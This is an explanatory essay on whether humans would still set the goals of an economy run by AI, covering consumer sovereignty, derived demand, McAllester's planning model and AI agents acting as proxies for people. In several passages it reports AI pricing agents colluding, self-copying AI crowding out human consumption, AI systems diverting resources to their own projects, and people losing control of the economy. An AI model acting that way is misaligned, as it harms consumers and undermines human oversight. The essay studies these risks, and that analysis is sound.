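# Whether Humans Would Still Set the Goals of an Economy Run by AI

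## What it means to set the goals of an economy

An economy turns labour, land, materials and machines into goods and services. Setting its goals means deciding what gets made, for whom, and which ways of making it a society will allow. People have always held the positions from which these decisions could be made, because people did the work, managed it and consumed most of the results. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the work, including the management. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people would then still set the goals, partly because they use one word for several things.

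The most basic distinction is between ends, which people want for their own sake, and means, which are ways of getting them. The British economist Lionel Robbins used this distinction in a definition of economics that is still in use. As Econlib quotes it, economics is the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between given ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". This definition covers how people use scarce means to reach ends that are already set, but not who sets those ends, which is the question that automation reopens.

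### From a cup of coffee back to the farm

Suppose a customer in Melbourne pays six Australian dollars for a coffee. *How much of your $6 coffee actually reaches the farmer?* (Needs, 2026) traces the supply chain back through a roaster, an importer, an exporter, a processor and often a local buyer to a farmer, who most likely has less than two hectares of trees. The farmer usually gets between 7 and 15 per cent of the price, which can be as little as 40 cents.

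Only the customer among these people buys coffee to drink it. That purchase is final demand, which is spending on things people want for their own use. The café buys roasted beans because it expects to sell cups, and the roaster buys green beans because it expects orders from cafés. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that what a business will buy depends on what it expects to sell. *Principles of Economics* (Marshall, 1890) explains the idea with bread, which satisfies a want directly, while the flour mill and the oven satisfy it only by helping to make bread.

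Marshall also gave a rule for how a buyer's wants travel back up the chain. For any given quantity of the finished product, the most that anyone will offer for one input is what remains of the selling price after paying for all the others:

*highest offer for the beans = price of the cup − cost of everything else that goes into it*

If rent, wages, milk, roasting and freight come to $5.60 for a six-dollar cup of coffee, the beans can sell for at most 40 cents. If customers will pay only $5.80, that maximum drops to 20 cents, even though nothing has changed on the farm. Marshall warned that the rule holds the other costs fixed, whereas in practice a change in one input tends to affect the others, and buyers look for substitutes.

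Similar arithmetic works for inputs that nobody trades. A firm that owns a roasting plant can value an hour of the plant's time by calculating how much that hour adds to the value of what the firm sells. This calculated value is called a shadow price. It lets a planner, human or machine, allocate things that consumers never buy, provided that the final product already has a value.

Official statistics define final demand more broadly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Final Demand‐Intermediate Demand (FD‐ID) System*, which organises US producer prices, includes capital investment, government purchases and exports in final demand, along with personal consumption. A computer or office building that a company buys as an investment therefore counts as final, as would the café's espresso machine. The narrower meaning is more useful for the question of goals, because counting a machine as final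 leaves open what its products are for. Final demand in the official sense could grow quickly even if households bought no more than before.

Even in the narrow sense, final demand is only a rough guide to ends. A customer may buy coffee because they like the taste, or because they need to stay awake through a night shift. In the second case, the coffee is final demand but the customer is using it as a means. Many other ends are never expressed through purchases, such as a clean river near the processing plant or a farm without child labour. Whether to permit child labour is a normative decision, meaning a decision about what to pursue or allow, whereas picking the cheapest shipping route is a decision about means unless that route harms somebody.

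### Agents and their principals

Software could take over many of the decisions along this chain. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent instructed to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The agent has to work out what to sell, to whom and how. It isn't told what the million dollars is for, and it can do the job without knowing.

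An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from the economics of contracts. Hadfield and Koh argue that a designer cannot specify every aim for an AI system, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every case. They warn that an AI agent may therefore be good at optimising while nobody can be sure what it is optimising. An agent often has several principals at once, such as the company that built the model, the business that deploys it and the customer who types the request, and these may want different things.

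*Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on welfare economics, uses the word "agent" more narrowly, for a non-human entity that functions as a self-directed economic decision-maker and whose welfare therefore counts in judging how well the economy does. The paper calls an AI system that merely acts for a human a delegate, and does not count its welfare. Acting autonomously and with strategic skill is not enough to make an AI system's welfare count. The ordinary technical term "AI agent" covers both kinds of system.

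A multi-agent system consists of many agents that divide work, negotiate or trade with one another. A customer's shopping agent might order from a café's agent, which restocks through a roaster's agent. Each agent acts for its own principal, and nobody has assigned any agent to manage the whole chain. Together, the agents can produce a result that no principal requested. For example, Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to collude on prices above the competitive level.

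Economists who study AI also divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction means estimating which outcomes will occur, and judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A shopping agent may accurately predict that the better café has a ten-minute queue. It still needs a judgment about whether the better coffee is worth the wait, and it must get that from its principal, guess it, or supply its own.

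In late 2026, agents do best at work whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which tested models for the evaluation nonprofit METR, found continued exponential gains in some abilities. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google are less than a thirtieth as long as benchmark-based estimates imply.

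### Three claims about where goals come from

Discussions of an automated economy often run together a conceptual claim, a prediction and a moral claim. Each needs its own kind of support.

It seems hard to deny that a goal must come from somewhere other than the method used to reach it. A method for finding the shortest route does not determine the destination, however good the method is. The source of a goal could be a person or a law. It could also be a training process that left a system with a leaning nobody chose, or selection, in which whatever copies itself fastest becomes most common. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of selection by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which AI can produce either a consumption good for humans or more copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from the sound ones. They spread until all economic activity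 consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

The predictive claim is that the goals will come from humans. Whether it is true depends on facts such as who will have money to spend, what the law will allow and whether firms will gain or lose by leaving people in charge. Events could prove it wrong, and it could hold for some decades and then fail.

The normative claim is that humans should set the economy's goals, and a person can hold it while expecting the opposite to happen. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says that an economy does not need humans or human demand and could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". He then adds that this is not what we want. An objection to his claim about what is possible would not refute his claim about what is desirable, or vice versa.

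People make mistakes when they move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Even if somebody must want the coffee, it doesn't follow that a human will. And even if humans ought to decide, it doesn't follow that they will, or that an economy would stop working if humans stopped directing it.

### Directing, working and benefiting

People direct an economy when their choices affect which ends it serves. They do this in at least four roles. Buyers choose what to spend money on, and the thesis that their choices ultimately determine what an economy produces is called consumer sovereignty. Owners decide what to do with their property, which ventures to fund and whom to put in charge. Managers turn broad aims into instructions for workers or AI agents. Citizens vote, and through governments they tax, prohibit, and buy some things collectively. In the coffee trade, for example, a customer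 might insist on Fairtrade beans, a café's owner might replace the café with a bakery, its manager might change roasters, and voters might support a law against imports from farms that use forced labour.

A person can hold some of these roles without the others. A pensioner with no shares and no staff still shops and votes. A society could hand every management post to AI while its shareholders, shoppers and voters remained human, and whether it lost much would depend on how well the remaining roles still worked. But the roles also depend on one another. Most people pay for their purchases out of wages, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that those with economic power can use it to influence policy.

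Working in an economy is different from directing it, although the same people now do much of both. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US output and payments for labour at around 60 per cent, so households supply most of the demand and earn most of their income by working. A barista making a customer's coffee is serving the customer's goal. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper on employment in a world where machines outperform people at every task, gives three reasons why some paid work would survive. It may still be efficient to leave people the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest. Customers may prefer a human to provide certain services. Some tasks are normative and may call for human moral judgment. Only the last kind of work clearly involves a say over goals. A barista who keeps a job because customers like a human face gains no influence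 over the coffee trade.

Work can still give people influence indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes and some workers' preference for certain industries among the ways people deliberately steer an economy. Workers have less bargaining power when their employer can replace them with AI.

Benefiting from an economy is also different from setting its goals. Trustees can make every decision about a fortune while only the heir benefits from it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whole populations disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through shares, public redistribution or a universal basic income, but their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks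 rich. Income or consumption figures would reveal absolute disempowerment but could miss relative disempowerment.

### Four positions and what divides them

Some think buyers' demand would still direct an automated economy, whether firms or networks of trading agents did the work. The policy writer Séb Krier argues in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025) that AI systems are "pulled and shaped by downstream demand". Others think choosing goals remains a human task however capable AI becomes, because, as Bau argues in *The Art of Wanting* (2026), skill at identifying goals does not give AI the authority to set them. A third view is that AI could choose goals without humans, and that an economy built on those goals could function, as Korinek's machine economy would. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push humans out of directing the economy, even if no AI system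 seeks power, because those who keep people in charge would lose ground to those who do not.

Krier's forecast conflicts with that of Kulveit and colleagues, but Bau's claim is chiefly about authority and could be correct under either forecast. If the economy had escaped human direction, the claim would amount to a complaint about that loss.

The positions differ mainly on three questions. The first is how well AI systems can tell what people want, including wants people have never put into words. The second is whose wants demand reflects, given that rich buyers influence it more than poor buyers and that sellers help shape buyers' tastes. The third is whether people with formal authority over AI agents, such as the right to own them, instruct them and switch them off, still control them once the agents are too fast and too numerous for those people to follow.

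## The case that buyers' demand would direct an automated economy

Long before AI, economists developed the belief that buyers direct production to explain, and often to defend, economies in which people did all the work. Its defenders now extend it to machines. They argue that any producer needs somebody to pay for the product, so the people who pay decide what gets made.

### From Smith's maxim to Mises's captain

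In 1776 Adam Smith called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production". He was attacking laws that protected manufacturers at their customers' expense, so he meant that production ought to serve consumers, not that it always did. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, notes that classical economists still wrote mostly about trade, production and labour.

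In 1871 Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, ranked goods by their distance from the consumer. Bread is a first-order good, flour is second-order and grain is third-order. He argued that higher-order goods have value only because people expect to get first-order goods from them. If smokers lost their taste for tobacco, the leaf, seed and specialised tools would become worthless along with the cigars, unless they had another use, however much labour had gone into them. Marshall's rule for the price of coffee beans quantifies the same idea.

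The English economist William Harold Hutt gave the thesis its name in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He called consumers sovereign as long as they had not handed over to political institutions the power they hold through buying and refusing to buy. Desmarais-Tremblay quotes the reviewer for *The Economic Journal*, who admitted to not understanding the phrase. Hutt meant consumer sovereignty as a standard for judging economic systems. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reproduces his view that economists can measure the achievements of production only as "a response to consumers' will".

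Persky (1993) explains in *Retrospectives* that Hutt's subject was the exercise of power in a free society, and that he had little interest in proving markets efficient. Any complex economy constrains people, because each person's demands limit what others can have. Hutt thought people could accept such constraints without resentment when they came impersonally from a market, provided everyone had equal opportunity.

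Some of Hutt's opponents agreed with him that consumers should direct production. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, socialists who helped found the London School of Economics, wrote in 1897 that consumers' needs and desires should be the main factor in deciding what to produce. They wanted cooperatives, municipalities and the state to do more of the producing because they believed that private firms could satisfy consumers by exploiting workers. One can therefore want consumers to direct an economy without wanting competing firms to run it, a distinction that matters again if a single AI system could plan production.

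Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, thought consumers already directed the economy. The biography *Mises: The Last Knight of Liberalism* traces this view to Menger and his follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. But Mises thought neither had satisfactorily explained how production comes to match what consumers want, and he tried to do so himself. His 1949 treatise, *Human Action*, compares the market to a ship. Entrepreneurs steer it, and a superficial observer would think they were in charge, but they have to obey the captain, who is the consumer.

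The threat of loss makes entrepreneurs obey consumers. An entrepreneur who makes things people do not want loses money and then goes bankrupt, and somebody who has served customers better takes over. Mises described owners as trustees "revocably appointed by an election daily repeated". Shops deal with consumers directly and pass their orders back to manufacturers by buying whatever lets the shops meet demand most cheaply. Manufacturers do the same with their own suppliers. In this way, Mises argued, consumers determine the prices of all the factors of production, including every worker's wage.

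The comparison with elections came from the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that every penny gives its spender a right to vote. Mises thought the market serves minorities better than politics does, because a small group of readers can still get lyric poetry if they will pay for it, while a losing party's voters may get nothing. He conceded that the rich have more votes, and he accepted monopoly pricing as the one real exception to consumers' supremacy.

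This mechanism would also work if the entrepreneur were an AI. An AI manager that kept ordering beans for coffee nobody bought would use up its firm's money, just as a human manager would. The mechanism works only if the firm depends on customers' payments, a rival can take its place, and somebody can enforce the bankruptcy by removing the failed manager and transferring the plant.

The ship metaphor makes the consumer's power sound more absolute than it is. Murray Rothbard, a later Austrian economist, complained in a passage that appears in the Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* that the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" had "misled even the best economists", many of whom used it as an ideal to make real markets look imperfect. A captain can forbid a change of course, but a customer can only reduce the income of a business that makes one. A café owner who closes on Sundays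 to go fishing loses the Sunday takings but keeps the café. Mises wrote that small departures from consumers' wishes merely reduce profits. An owner with large reserves, or an AI system in charge of them, could keep up such departures for years despite the lost income.

### Why businesses buy

Business demand is usually derived demand, so it is only as sound as the sales forecast behind it. Suppose a café can buy a second espresso machine for $12,000 and makes $1 on each extra cup after the cost of making it. If the owner expects to sell 3,000 extra cups a year, the machine pays for itself in four years. If the owner expects 1,500, it takes eight, and the machine may wear out first. Orders for the machine's manufacturer, and for the steelworks that supplies it, therefore depend on the owner's forecast of how much coffee customers will buy.

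That forecast can be wrong. In an essay on Hutt, the Mises Institute describes production as conforming to "anticipated consumer preferences", and "anticipated" is an important qualification. Months or years pass between the order for a machine and the sale of the last cup it makes. During that time, producers direct labour and steel according to their guess about what customers will want. Customers can correct the guess only afterwards, when the café makes a loss.

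A forecast can keep a long chain of businesses going, but businesses cannot survive indefinitely on one another's orders. If a chip maker, a data centre and a software firm sell only to each other, every dollar one receives is a dollar another has paid, so the group takes in no more cash than it spends. If they also buy electricity from outside, the group loses money every month. To continue, they need customers outside the group, or investors who expect such customers to appear.

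Economists have to say "usually" because some spending has other motives. A government may buy missiles, and an investor may buy a building only to sell it to a more optimistic investor. The accounting argument also fails if the group owns its own power stations and mines and so pays nobody outside. *Ascended Economy?* describes this extreme as "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists".

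### Krier's argument from demand

Séb Krier leads policy development at Google DeepMind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He spoke in a personal capacity on the Justified Posteriors podcast episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. His 2025 post, *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"*, criticises the debate about advanced AI for concentrating on supply. He says people discuss research and the growing size of models as if developers built these systems in a vacuum. He thinks this leads them to scenarios where AGIs do things for their own sake.

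Krier expects AGI to consist of many models and products that connect to existing markets and bureaucracies. He considers a stock market an alien kind of intelligence too, because it reduces the world to prices and processes more information than any person could. He predicts that developers will build many specialised systems of different sizes because that will be profitable, and he credits the researcher Eric Drexler with anticipating this. He adds that developers should still test their models and try to understand them.

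In Mises's terms, the argument is that a developer has to recover the high cost of training and operating a model from its customers. A hospital will pay for software that reads scans, and a retailer for software that forecasts how much stock to order, but neither has any reason to pay for a system that pursues its own projects. A developer that sold such systems would lose business to one that did not.

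Buyers' demand explains which AI products reach the market better than it explains what those products will do afterwards. Customers can reward only the behaviour they observe. A retailer that uses an AI system to forecast stock will soon find out whether the forecasts are accurate, but the forecasts won't show how the same system would behave if it controlled the firm's bank account. Commercial pressure can therefore remove faults that annoy buyers while leaving tendencies that appear only when the system has more power.

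In 2026 Krier took the argument further in his essay *The Cyborg Era*. The title refers to a period of ten to twenty years, by his estimate, when people and AI both contribute to most kinds of work. People keep a place in production as long as a person working with AI does even slightly better than AI alone, or where customers want a human involved. The period ends when people only get in the way, computing power is abundant and the other bottlenecks have gone. Krier argues that even then people would remain the beneficiaries. If they wanted an underwater theme park, superintelligent systems would build it, ideally without people taking part in the construction.

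So Krier's claim about who directs the economy does not depend on his claim about jobs. The visitors to the theme park need not have worked, as long as the builders start work because of what the visitors want.

### McAllester's model of total automation

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) uses mathematics to examine what it would mean for an economy to serve consumers if no human took part in making or managing anything. He adapts a method for planning production that the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich published in 1939. Kantorovich shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics for that work.

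The model contains a list of commodities and a list of processes. A process is like a recipe. When it runs at a rate of one, it uses up certain amounts of some commodities and produces certain amounts of others. Nature also supplies some commodities, such as land, at a fixed rate, which McAllester calls the endowment. The net output of commodity *i* is then:

*xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ (Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)*

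Here *zₖ* is the rate at which process *k* runs, and *Outₖᵢ* and *Inₖᵢ* are the amounts of commodity *i* that the process makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. A plan sets a rate for every process. It is feasible if no commodity's net output is negative, because an economy cannot use more of a thing than it has.

McAllester calls a commodity internal if other processes use up all that is available, leaving a net output of zero. His example is an engine that goes into a car and that consumers never see on sale. The other commodities reach consumers, at prices where human buyers would take exactly the quantities on offer. Internal commodities have no consumer price, so McAllester enters their price as zero.

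He then defines the purpose of the economy as maximising consumption weighted by price, which is the sum of each net output multiplied by its price. A plan passes the test if no small, feasible change in the rates would increase the value of output at current prices.

Kantorovich's result gives a way to check every possible change to an entire economy without relying on a central planner. A plan passes the test if, and only if, one can assign a shadow price to each internal commodity so that every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If an idle process could make a profit at those prices, starting it would turn inputs into something more valuable, so the plan could not have been the best available. The owner of a single process can check its profit without knowing anything about the rest of the economy. McAllester finds it ironic that a Soviet planner showed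 how closely ideal planning resembles a market of competing firms.

A process breaks even here when its revenue equals the full value of everything it uses, including scarce natural resources. A process with zero profit can therefore still generate a large income for whoever owns those resources.

### Bread, films and the value of energy

McAllester lets prices vary with the quantities on sale, but the logic is easier to follow with prices that stay fixed at first. Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy a day, and two units of energy make one unit of compute (computing power). A loaf of bread takes one unit of energy and one of compute, since machines run the bakery. A film takes two units of compute. People buy bread and films, but not energy or compute.

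A loaf takes three units of energy and a film takes four, including the energy used to produce the compute. If bread sells for $6 and films for $4, a unit of energy earns $2 in bread and $1 in films. The best plan is to make only bread, which gives 33⅓ loaves worth $200. One more unit of energy would produce another third of a loaf, worth $2, so the shadow price of energy is $2. A unit of compute takes two units of energy to produce, so its shadow price is $4.

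Now suppose that films become more popular and their price rises to $10. A unit of energy can earn $2.50 in films, compared with $2 in bread. The economy switches entirely to films and makes 25 of them, worth $250. A unit of energy is now worth $2.50 and a unit of compute $5, although neither the power stations nor the computers have changed.

| Process | Profit per unit, films at $4 | Profit per unit, films at $10 |
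|---|---|---|
| Making compute from 2 energy | $0 | $0 |
| Baking a loaf from 1 energy and 1 compute | $0 | −$1.50 |
| Making a film from 2 compute | −$4 | $0 |

In each case the processes in use break even and the idle one would make a loss, as Kantorovich's result requires. The same accounts can be used to detect an improvement. Suppose that, while bread is the better product, an engineer finds a way to make a unit of compute from 1.5 units of energy. At the old shadow prices, the new method costs $3 and yields compute worth $4, and this $1 profit shows that the old plan is no longer the best. Once the economy adopts the method, it can bake 40 loaves, and the value of a unit of energy rises to $2.40.

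Letting prices vary changes one part of this story. Suppose the economy has the original technology and buyers spend $200 a day, half on bread and half on films. For both processes to break even, a loaf must cost as much as three units of energy and a film as much as four. Energy is then worth $2, bread costs $6 and films cost $8, and the economy makes 16⅔ loaves and 12½ films. If buyers now spend three quarters of their money on films, these prices stay the same, but the economy makes 18¾ films and 8⅓ loaves. The technology fixes the price of a film relative to a loaf, and buyers decide how much of each to make. Their wants still direct production, but the change doesn't show up in prices.

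Because prices vary, designers who instruct an AI system to maximise total sales could also cause shortages. Suppose buyers would pay $30 a film if only ten were available. Ten films would bring in $300, more than the $250 from 25 films at $10 each, so the system would make only ten and leave 60 units of energy idle. This is the monopoly pricing that Mises treated as an exception. The plan fails McAllester's test, which values each change at current prices, because one more film would add $30 of output and use only idle energy. He warns more generally that the procedure by which an automated economy adjusts production may have "alignment vulnerabilities", since his test applies only to the state the economy finally reaches.

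A plan can also pass the test without giving people what they want. In the economy that makes only bread, suppose households would gladly pay $7 for a unit of compute to run an assistant at home. Selling compute to them would earn $3.50 per unit of energy, far more than bread does. But nobody has offered it to them, so compute counts as an internal commodity with a consumer price of zero, and the plan passes. McAllester acknowledges this gap. In a market, an entrepreneur might close it by guessing that the demand exists, but in a fully automated economy, some AI system would have to make that guess.

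### What the model takes for granted

McAllester's prices are human prices by definition, so he assumes that people hold the money. In the bread example, nobody earns a wage, because nobody works, and no process makes a profit, so the whole $200 goes to whoever owns the 100 units of energy. People can buy the bread only if they own the energy, or tax its owner and share out the proceeds. Otherwise, the prices will reflect somebody else's wants. McAllester suggests that prices would represent human values better if all consumers had the same universal basic income, but he leaves unequal purchasing power out of the model, along with any influence that sellers have over tastes.

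He also assumes that the system is already trying to maximise the value of consumption at market prices. His mathematics gives no reason to expect that an AI system would adopt this aim or keep it, and the calculation works just as well with weights other than market prices. Suppose an AI planner values each film at $10, while people will pay only $4. It will make 25 films and no bread, give energy a shadow price of $2.50, and find that every process in use breaks even, so its accounts will show no sign of a problem.

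A market could expose the mistake. Bakers free to bid for energy would offer up to $2 a unit. A film maker would then have to pay $8 for the energy in a film that sells for $4, and would soon run out of money. A planner that owned all the energy would not have to outbid anyone. Competing firms and a central planner can satisfy the same equations, as Kantorovich showed, but only the firms need customers' money to stay in business. The case that buyers' demand would direct production is therefore stronger for an economy of many firms than for one run by a single AI system.

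### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with much of *The Cyborg Era*. He thinks that if people stay in control, many could well keep their jobs through the period Krier describes. But he objects to the claim that people would remain the beneficiaries afterwards. He thinks Krier asserts this without justifying it or stating the assumptions behind it.

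Mowshowitz argues that most forecasts about AI and employment tacitly assume that somebody will keep the economy under human control and running for human benefit. They also assume that people will stay alive and keep roughly their present system of government and private property rights. He expects none of this by default. He thinks that if developers release sufficiently capable AI into the economy, people will lose control of the future and quite likely all die.

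The objection applies directly to the underwater theme park. In Mises's market, a builder responds to a customer because the builder needs the money. Superintelligent systems that already controlled the energy, factories and building sites might have no use for human money. Anyone who says they would build the park because people demand it is assuming that they would still have a reason to meet human demand.

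Krier's best reply starts from the fact that people and their institutions own the power stations and data centres today, and that AI developers depend on customers who can leave. Anyone who predicts that this will end has to explain how. A firm whose AI system diverted computing power to its own projects would have higher costs than its rivals, and its shareholders would have a reason to replace the system. On this view, Krier's argument is more than a bare assertion because it describes existing pressures that would resist a change.

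The reply is somewhat persuasive when one firm drifts gradually while the firms around it still serve their customers. It is less persuasive if human supervision is what raises a firm's costs, because competition would then favour firms that drop it. It also assumes that shareholders can dismiss an AI manager and that a court can enforce the dismissal, which are among the things Mowshowitz says forecasters take for granted. As long as people own the scarce resources and can enforce their ownership against AI systems, producers have a strong reason to make what people want. But demand cannot itself secure that ownership, because customers influence a producer only if they have money that the producer needs and cannot simply take.

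## The case that networks of AI agents need human preferences as an input

Suppose people keep ownership of the scarce resources, and AI agents buy, sell and organise for them. People's wants can then direct production only if the agents pass them on. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisages agents acting as "our faithful representatives". The case for expecting human direction to survive in such a network is that the agents need it, because they can bargain and divide up work, but bargaining doesn't determine which result is worth having.

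### From a wish to a finished task

Ana wants to play tennis with her sister on Saturday morning, and the local court has one hour free. Her agent starts with what she has given it, which may be an instruction to book the court if it isn't too expensive, or only a record of past bookings. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may fail to work out what the person it acts for wants. People cannot state all their preferences (nobody could rank every title on Netflix), and an agent can misinterpret the ones they do state. The difficulty grows with the number of things a person cares about. A house seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other features.

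The agent fills the gaps with a model of the person that predicts what she would choose in cases she never mentioned. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting agent that detects a buyer's unspoken liking for parks and large windows, and prompts the buyer to think about it. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) relies more on direct questions. It describes an auction for bundles of goods in which AI proxies question each bidder in ordinary language and the auctioneer communicates only with the proxies. (In the experiments, language models also played the bidders.) The auction therefore can't take into account anything a proxy fails to learn about its bidder.

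Next, the agent has to turn its model into an offer that other agents can compare with theirs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. Either assistant can give way in return for a payment in virtual currency, then spend that currency later on a request that matters more to its user. A sensible bid therefore depends on both the accommodation and everything else the user wants.

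Once the agents settle who gets what and at what price, they split the winner's wish into tasks. If Ana gets the court, the court's agent schedules a robot to sweep it, and her own agent orders a taxi, whose agent reserves a charging point. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along such a chain, so that the agent serving the user rewards the agents that helped it, and they reward their own helpers. This is derived demand again, with software agents in place of the roaster and the importer.

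In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings based on what their owners said they wanted. In December 2025 the AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers became instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to swap the goods.

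One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had apparently judged his taste very well, but his taste alone didn't show whether he wanted a second snowboard.

### More agents, more subgoals

Every agent in the tennis example has a goal, and most got that goal from another agent. The robot sweeps the court because somebody has booked it, and the taxi needs charging because it has a passenger to collect. Splitting the taxi booking among ten specialised agents would create ten more goals. All the agents' goals would become pointless if Ana no longer wanted to play, whereas she would still want to play if the robot broke down.

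Adding more agents cannot supply the missing purpose either. A thousand agents could forecast the weather, the traffic and the other bids and still have no figure for how much Ana values an hour with her sister. They could estimate it from her messages and past spending, but they would then be using information about Ana as an input.

A network of AI agents needs a preference to start from, but it need not be a human one. In an Anthropic experiment, an employee named Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Mikaela supplied the money and the permission, but she had not asked for ping-pong balls. A network needs human preferences only if people design it to serve those preferences.

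Even when the first preference is human, it can change on the way. *Post-AGI Economies* expresses the gap between what the last agent in a chain pursues and what is good for the principal as a sum:

*final gap = change at the first link + change at the second link + … + change at the last link*

Suppose Ana's agent overstates the value of arriving early by $2, and the taxi firm's agent overstates it by another $3. The firm's agent will then act as though arriving early were worth $5 more to Ana than it is. If the firm's agent had instead understated the value by $2, the two errors would have cancelled out.

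The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) warns that in a network of millions of agents with feedback loops, a tiny misunderstanding of the first instruction could compound with every cycle instead of just adding to other errors. That is possible where an agent's output comes back to it as an input, though CIP doesn't measure how often it would happen. It proposes a "representative agent", a detailed model of the person that stays in the network and checks the other agents' work against that person's preferences, goals and values. This helps only as far as the model is accurate, so CIP also wants continual tests of how well such agents represent people.

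### One court and two bidders

The free hour at the tennis court can show the loss a misreading causes. Suppose Ana values the hour at $12 and another player, Ben, values it at $7. The court holds a second-price auction, in which each agent submits one sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

If both agents bid what the hour is worth to the people they represent, Ana wins and pays $7. The hour is worth $12 to her, so she gains $5. The court collects $7, so she and the court are together $12 better off. Her agent has no reason to bid less than $12. Bidding $10 would not lower the price, which depends on Ben's bid, and would lose her the hour if Ben's bid were $11.

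Now suppose Ana's agent wrongly estimates that the hour is worth $6 to her. Ben wins and pays $6 for an hour worth $7 to him. It would have been worth $12 to Ana, so $5 of value is lost.

| Bids | Winner | Price | True value to the winner | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana $12, Ben $7 | Ana | $7 | $12 | $0 |
| Ana $9, Ben $7 | Ana | $7 | $12 | $0 |
| Ana $6, Ben $7 | Ben | $6 | $7 | $5 |
| Ana $12, Ben $15 | Ben | $12 | $7 | $5 |

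A misreading wastes value here only if it changes who wins. Misreading Ana's value as $9 does no harm because the winner stays the same. In the last row, Ben's agent overrates his interest in tennis, so he wins and pays $12 for something worth $7 to him.

The court's records would all look normal, because the highest bid won and the winner paid the right price. To discover a mistake, somebody would have to ask both players how much the hour was worth to them.

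### When proxy shoppers' errors distort prices

Hadfield and Koh describe the same problem for whole markets. They expect AI agents to act as proxy consumers whose choices won't fully match what people prefer. Even if prices stay the same, people end up with the wrong goods, as if they had made the mistakes themselves. The proxies' mistakes can also move prices, so that they no longer reflect how much people want one good relative to another.

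Both effects appear in the auction. Ana loses her game, and the price falls from $7 to $6. Suppose the court could open for a second hour at a cost of $6.50. At a price of $7, the court opens, and this is worthwhile because Ben would value the extra hour at $7. At $6, the court stays shut for that hour, even though Ana now has no hour and would value one at $12.

According to Hadfield and Koh, the effect on prices disappears if the market is so large that each consumer has little influence on the price, and if the proxies' errors average zero and are independent of one another.

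Imagine 10,000 households that each want ten hours of a cleaning robot's time a month. Each household's agent gets this wrong by two hours, and a separate coin toss decides whether it orders twelve hours or eight. Total orders will almost always fall within 600 hours of the correct 100,000, so the price will barely move, but every household will still have two hours too many or too few.

If all the agents run on the same model, a single coin toss may decide whether they all order too much or too little. The average error is still zero, but total orders will be either 120,000 hours or 80,000. If the model always errs upwards, manufacturers will build robots to supply 20,000 hours a month that nobody wanted. Shared errors are plausible because, as Shahidi and colleagues note, some providers build their agents on other firms' models. Platforms also have a motive to supply agents that steer shoppers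 towards the products the platform prefers.

A gap between preferences and choices does not always hurt consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. But small errors do more harm when tastes have many dimensions. In Liang's 2025 model of "AI clones", also cited by Hadfield and Koh, people can let imperfect copies of themselves search an infinite population for a partner. When enough traits matter, they would do better to meet just two people in person.

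Sellers will also adapt to the proxies. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) points out that sellers choose the prices and descriptions an AI buyer responds to, so an accurate buyer may not leave consumers better off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform whose prices adjust once an AI agent does the shopping. In the model, if both of the platform's prices fall, no consumer is worse off than without the agent. If both rise, people who keep buying the same product pay more.

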